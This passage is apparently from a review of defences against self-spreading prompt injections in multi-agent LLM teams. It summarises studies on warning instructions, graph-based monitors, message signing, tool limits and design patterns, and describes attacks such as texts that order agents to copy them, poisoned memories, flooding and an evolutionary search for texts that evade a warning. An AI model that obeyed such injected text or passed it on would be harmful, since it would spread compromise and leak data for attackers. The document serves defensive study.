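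### A warning paragraph

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the warning in their chain of two-agent conversations. They added a paragraph to the end of SOUL.md, the file that becomes part of an agent's instructions. The paragraph describes ideas that spread from agent to agent, explains that a request to do something and pass it on is the sign of such an idea, and instructs the agent to refuse. They used the first version they generated, without tuning it.

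With the warning paragraph in place, none of the texts that carried orders spread. In many conversations the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the hostile text from its own SOUL.md. Where agents meet repeatedly, the warning therefore reduces the number of carriers as well as protecting the agent that has it.

The researchers then ran their evolutionary search against warned agents. The model that rewrote the texts could read the failed conversations, so it knew what it had to get around. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, nothing had spread beyond one hop. Usually the infected agent couldn't convince the first agent it met. In rare cases that first agent carried out the harmful act but refused to pass the text on, so the warning stopped the spread but didn't prevent all harm. Only one rewritten cryptocurrency advertisement could still spread, and it made a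 single hop about 5% of the time. It hinted that agents should copy it instead of ordering them to.

The search tried each text in only three conversations per hop, over two hops. If a text infects a warned agent with probability q, it gets through both hops in such a test with probability

(1 − (1 − q)³)².

For q = 0.2 this is 24%, so the search could easily have missed one moderately successful text, but it is unlikely to have missed many. Even if every text had q = 0.05, which is so weak that the infection would soon die out in a chain, 150 tests would have produced at least one two-hop success about 95% of the time.

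Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also can't rule out a text that uses a jailbreak to make the model ignore its instructions, including the warning, and their search didn't use known jailbreaks. They think a language model asked to write such texts is unlikely to produce subtle ones. Every text they found that spread well contained explicit orders to copy it, which is what the warning describes. They still conclude that defenders currently have the advantage, because a small change to the warning should defeat a text that gets past it. That is plausible for the texts they could generate. But their search was small compared with the attacks Nasr and colleagues used against published defences, so it doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do.

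The test also didn't show whether the warning would block legitimate requests, because the agents in the chain had no legitimate reason to relay instructions. Agents in a team do this routinely. Suppose the purchasing manager wants every agent to give prices in euros. The document reader would convert its prices, then ask the database agent to do the same and pass the request on to the coder. A database agent that applied the warning literally would refuse the request.

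The warning also leaves out attacks that contain no instruction to copy them, such as a single order to include the supplier accounts or the false error message that Triedman and colleagues used to get an orchestrator to run a file.

### The security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback most directly in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated agents working towards a shared goal, let an attacker take over one of them, and saw malicious instructions spread over several hops. They tried two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines". A vaccine is a false memory, placed in an agent's history, of having already handled a malicious message safely.

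The defences reduced the spread, but they tended to make the agents worse at working together. The "tax" in the paper's title refers to this loss, which varied in size between defences.

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the setting as a small community in a simulated chemical plant, with a very limited set of tools. Their own warning is an instruction, so it may also make agents less cooperative. But it names one specific pattern, which should give agents less reason to distrust everything else. Testing the warning in a team whose agents relay real work would show which effect is larger.

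### Finding and repairing infected agents

A team can use a separate monitor instead of relying on each agent's judgement. *G-Safeguard* (2025) treats the team as a graph, with agents as points and message routes as lines between them. It uses a graph neural network, a model that classifies each point based partly on its neighbours, to find agents whose messages look like an attacker's, and then cuts their connections. The researchers tested it on chains, trees, stars and random networks, and on teams larger than those it had trained on.

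Cutting off the attacker can come too late, because the agents it has already persuaded go on repeating what it told them. *INFA-Guard*, from January 2026, therefore distinguishes attack agents, which the attacker controls from the start, from infected agents. Any other agent counts as infected in round k if its first answer was right but its answer in round k is wrong. In a preliminary experiment, the attackers acted for one round before the defence began. When the defence dealt with only the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

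The detector turns each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each agent, it uses the latest message, the change since the previous round and the average so far. The change matters because a newly infected agent suddenly starts writing differently. From these three inputs, the detector estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

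It also uses the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. An agent can only be infected if one of its neighbours is an attacker or infected. During training, a penalty discourages the detector from reporting isolated infections:

penalty = P · (1 − a)² · (1 − b)²

P is the estimated probability that the agent is infected, a is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours, and b is the highest infection probability among them. If P = 0.8 and no neighbour looks suspicious (a = b = 0.1), the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour is very probably an attacker (a = 0.9), the penalty drops below 0.01. When the detector still finds an isolated suspect during a run, it either clears that agent or starts to suspect the agent's neighbours, depending on how close the nearest known attacker is and whether the suspicion is growing.

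The defence replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It keeps an infected agent in the team but uses a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) to remove the harmful content from its reply.

The attacks were misleading arguments about test questions, harmful instructions in tool results, and poisoned memories. In the table, attack success is the share of agents in randomly connected teams that behaved maliciously or wrongly after three rounds.

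| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tool results | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
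| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Averaged over the ten pairs of attack and model, attacks succeed 43% of the time without a defence, 16% with G-Safeguard and 10% with INFA-Guard. The paper's headline reduction of 33% is therefore in percentage points, and G-Safeguard, the older defence, already achieves 27 of them.

The benefit of the extra step is clearest in the tool attack on GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, attack success rose from 37.5% in the first round to 67.5% in the third. With G-Safeguard it rose from 9.3% to 13.1%, while with INFA-Guard it fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. In the question-answering attacks, part of the gain may come from the rewriting model, GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and is also told to give the correct answer when it rewrites an infected reply. G-Safeguard has no rewriting model. This difference can't easily explain the gain in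 the tool attack, which doesn't depend on knowing an answer.

INFA-Guard adds 7.2% to the text the team's models read and 9.3% to what they write, while some rival defences add more than 200%. It also worked in larger teams without retraining, lowering attack success in the third round from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. All these results come from teams under attack, so they don't show how often the monitor would replace or rewrite a healthy agent.

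Three differences from prompt infection limit what the numbers mean for the purchasing pipeline.

- The infected agents in the tests mostly repeated false answers or harmful behaviour. They didn't have to copy a block of instructions.
- The attackers were agents inside the team, and a copy of another agent could take their place. In the purchasing pipeline, the first agent to fall is the document reader. A copy of the coder couldn't do its job, and a fresh document reader would open the same PDF.
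- The monitor needs at least one round of messages before it can act, as the paper acknowledges. In a straight chain that runs once, the records could be gone by then.

The researchers also note that the detector needs labelled attack examples to train on. It seems best suited to teams that discuss a problem over several rounds, where a slow response still prevents most of the damage.

### Signing and checking messages

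Paul and Nandy report the largest reductions in attack success of any study in this group. They attacked their financial-document team in 14 ways, using 50 texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They reported the highest success rate among the three models. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

They added four defences to the instructions that already told agents to refuse unauthorised requests:

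- Each message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it, and the receiver sets unsigned messages aside.
- A filter at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of each message and uses a small classifier to look for instructions.
- Software outside the models limits each agent to the tools of its role.
- A monitor compares the traffic between agents with the expected workflow.

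| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filter added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper gives an overall drop from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure is the average of the categories, weighted by the number of attack types in each. The same calculation for the last row gives

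(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%.

The paper's 4.2% is the unweighted average of the first two categories. That may be where the number comes from, since the paper attributes the remaining successes to direct and indirect attacks. If this is a mistake, it makes the defences look slightly worse than they were. Other figures are harder to reconcile with the test as described. With 50 attempts for each of the four attacks between agents, a rate of 2.8% would mean 5.6 successes out of 200.

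The result for signing has a more serious problem. In response poisoning, one of the four attacks between agents, a hijacked agent puts instructions into its own output. According to Paul and Nandy, signing prevents this because injected instructions can't forge a signature. But the attack doesn't require a forged signature, because the hijacked agent's own signature is genuine, just as its name is under LLM tagging.

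The explanation also doesn't account for the reported rate. The paper lists three attacks that signing prevents but omits the fourth, in which an agent writes so much that the receiver can no longer see its instructions. That attack succeeded 28% of the time without the new defences. If signing stopped the other three completely and didn't affect this one, the average across the four would be 7%, more than twice the reported 2.8%.

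The rate could be this low if the hostile text was inserted directly into the channel between agents instead of being sent by an agent. The messages would then lack valid signatures, and the receiver would discard them. That would fairly test signing against an intruder who tampers with messages in transit, which signing is good at stopping, but it wouldn't test prompt infection. Paul and Nandy don't describe how they delivered these attacks, so the 2.8% shouldn't be read as the rate at which a hijacked agent can infect the next.

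The record of contributors could help more than the signature. A database agent could use it to see that a request came from an agent that had read a supplier's file, and refuse it. However, the paper only describes receivers that check signatures, and refusing requests on this basis would be hard in the purchasing pipeline, where every request after the first step is based on the PDF.

The boundary filter worked well against hostile tool outputs but had no effect on attacks between agents, where the rate stayed at 31%. This is odd, because the filter also checks messages between agents, and its length limit should have reduced the flooding attack. Perhaps the classifier can't tell hostile orders from the ones agents normally give each other.

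Signing and filtering add little delay. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and filtering takes 12, which adds 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job that would otherwise last 4.8 seconds. The filter also wrongly flags 2.3% of legitimate material. If that rate applies independently to each message, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in about 30% of such jobs. How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged messages.

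Paul and Nandy revised their texts to get past the agents' instructions, but tested the new defences with a fixed set of texts. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better. The paper is marked as part of the proceedings of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The conference's website lists the abstract, but not whether the paper belonged to the main programme or a workshop.

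### What a hijacked team is still allowed to do

Unlike the defences above, limits on tools don't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Paul and Nandy found that role-based limits stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. The check runs in ordinary software, so even a completely hijacked retrieval agent can't run code. The same limits left attacks between agents at 31%, since an agent doesn't need a tool to write a hostile message.

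For a self-replicating attack, the limits of any one agent matter less than those of the whole team. Let Tᵢ be the set of tools that agent i may use and S the set of infected agents. The attacker then controls every tool in

R = ⋃ Tᵢ, for all i in S.

Role-based limits give each agent only a few tools, which protects the company well while only one agent is infected. Each time the infection spreads to another agent, that agent's tools are added to those the infected agents already have. In the purchasing pipeline, once all three agents are infected, their combined tools include access to the purchase records and an internet connection.

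To limit the theft, the company has to deny every agent an ability that the theft requires. If the coder can draw charts but neither it nor any other agent can reach the internet, infected agents can't send the records out, however far the infection spreads. But the team also can't fetch anything from the web, such as today's exchange rate. Nor does this restriction stop an infected writer from putting a false bank account in the final report, since that takes no special tool.

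*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reached a similar conclusion from attacks on three open-source agent frameworks. Access control based on permissions didn't stop its self-spreading text, because every step used actions that the agents were allowed to take. The paper instead looks at the order of events. Text from outside gets into a file that lasts, a model later reads that file, and the agent then does something risky. In the paper's notation,

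W ≺ R ≺ A,

where W is the write, R the later read (not the set of tools above), A the risky action, and ≺ stands for "happens before".

Its defence breaks this sequence by preventing models from rereading files that outside text has touched, locking configuration files and keeping free-form summaries out of trusted memory. If an agent has to read outside text, it loses its high-risk tools afterwards. The researchers report that the defence blocked all the attack chains they had demonstrated while preserving legitimate work. They also prove that it blocks such worms as long as the software keeps labelling outside text.

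That condition is hard to meet in a team. A language model rewrites what it reads, so the software has to label everything an agent writes after reading outside text. In the purchasing pipeline, the label would pass from the PDF to the reader's list, then to the database agent's figures and the coder's input. If running code counts as high-risk, the coder can't run its code and the manager gets no chart.

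### Keeping hostile text away from the agents that act

The remaining option is to redesign the team so that hostile text never reaches an agent with powerful tools. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that models will remain vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This covers the agent's output as well as its tools, because the output can manipulate another agent. They describe six ways to achieve this.

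| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Put an injection in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong value |
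| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and a model with tools handles the results without seeing them | Falsify the results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that then processes the untrusted text | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Put an injection in text that remains |

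In the purchasing pipeline, the company could allow the document reader to return only pairs of product numbers and prices, and have ordinary software reject anything else. An attacker could still falsify a price or leave out a product, but the infection would stop at the document reader however the attack was worded, because a list of numbers can't contain an instruction to copy itself. This would hold even if the later agents were as easy to fool as before. The restriction is a much stronger guarantee than a warning, as long as it covers every route out of the reader, including any free-text field for remarks.

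Map-reduce and the dual-LLM pattern both put a barrier where an infection has to cross, between a model that reads and a model that acts. Paul and Nandy object that the six patterns isolate single agents and don't deal with trust between agents, but that is true of only some of them.

These defences make the team less able to handle situations nobody planned for. If the supplier writes in its price list that prices exclude 20% tax, a reader limited to product numbers and prices can't report it, and the comparison comes out wrong. The company could add a field for the tax rate, but it would have to anticipate the need. A plan fixed before the file is opened has a similar weakness. If the PDF turns out to be a scanned image, the team can't call the coder for text recognition unless the plan already included that step.

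Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explore this trade-off in ten case studies. They find four patterns suitable for an assistant that searches and sorts files, but only one, the dual-LLM pattern, for a software engineering agent, whose work is hard to describe in advance.

The company can ask a person to confirm actions that no pattern can rule out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive steps, but warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. A purchasing manager who has to confirm every database query will soon stop reading them, so confirmation works best for the few actions that can't be undone, such as changing a supplier's payment account.
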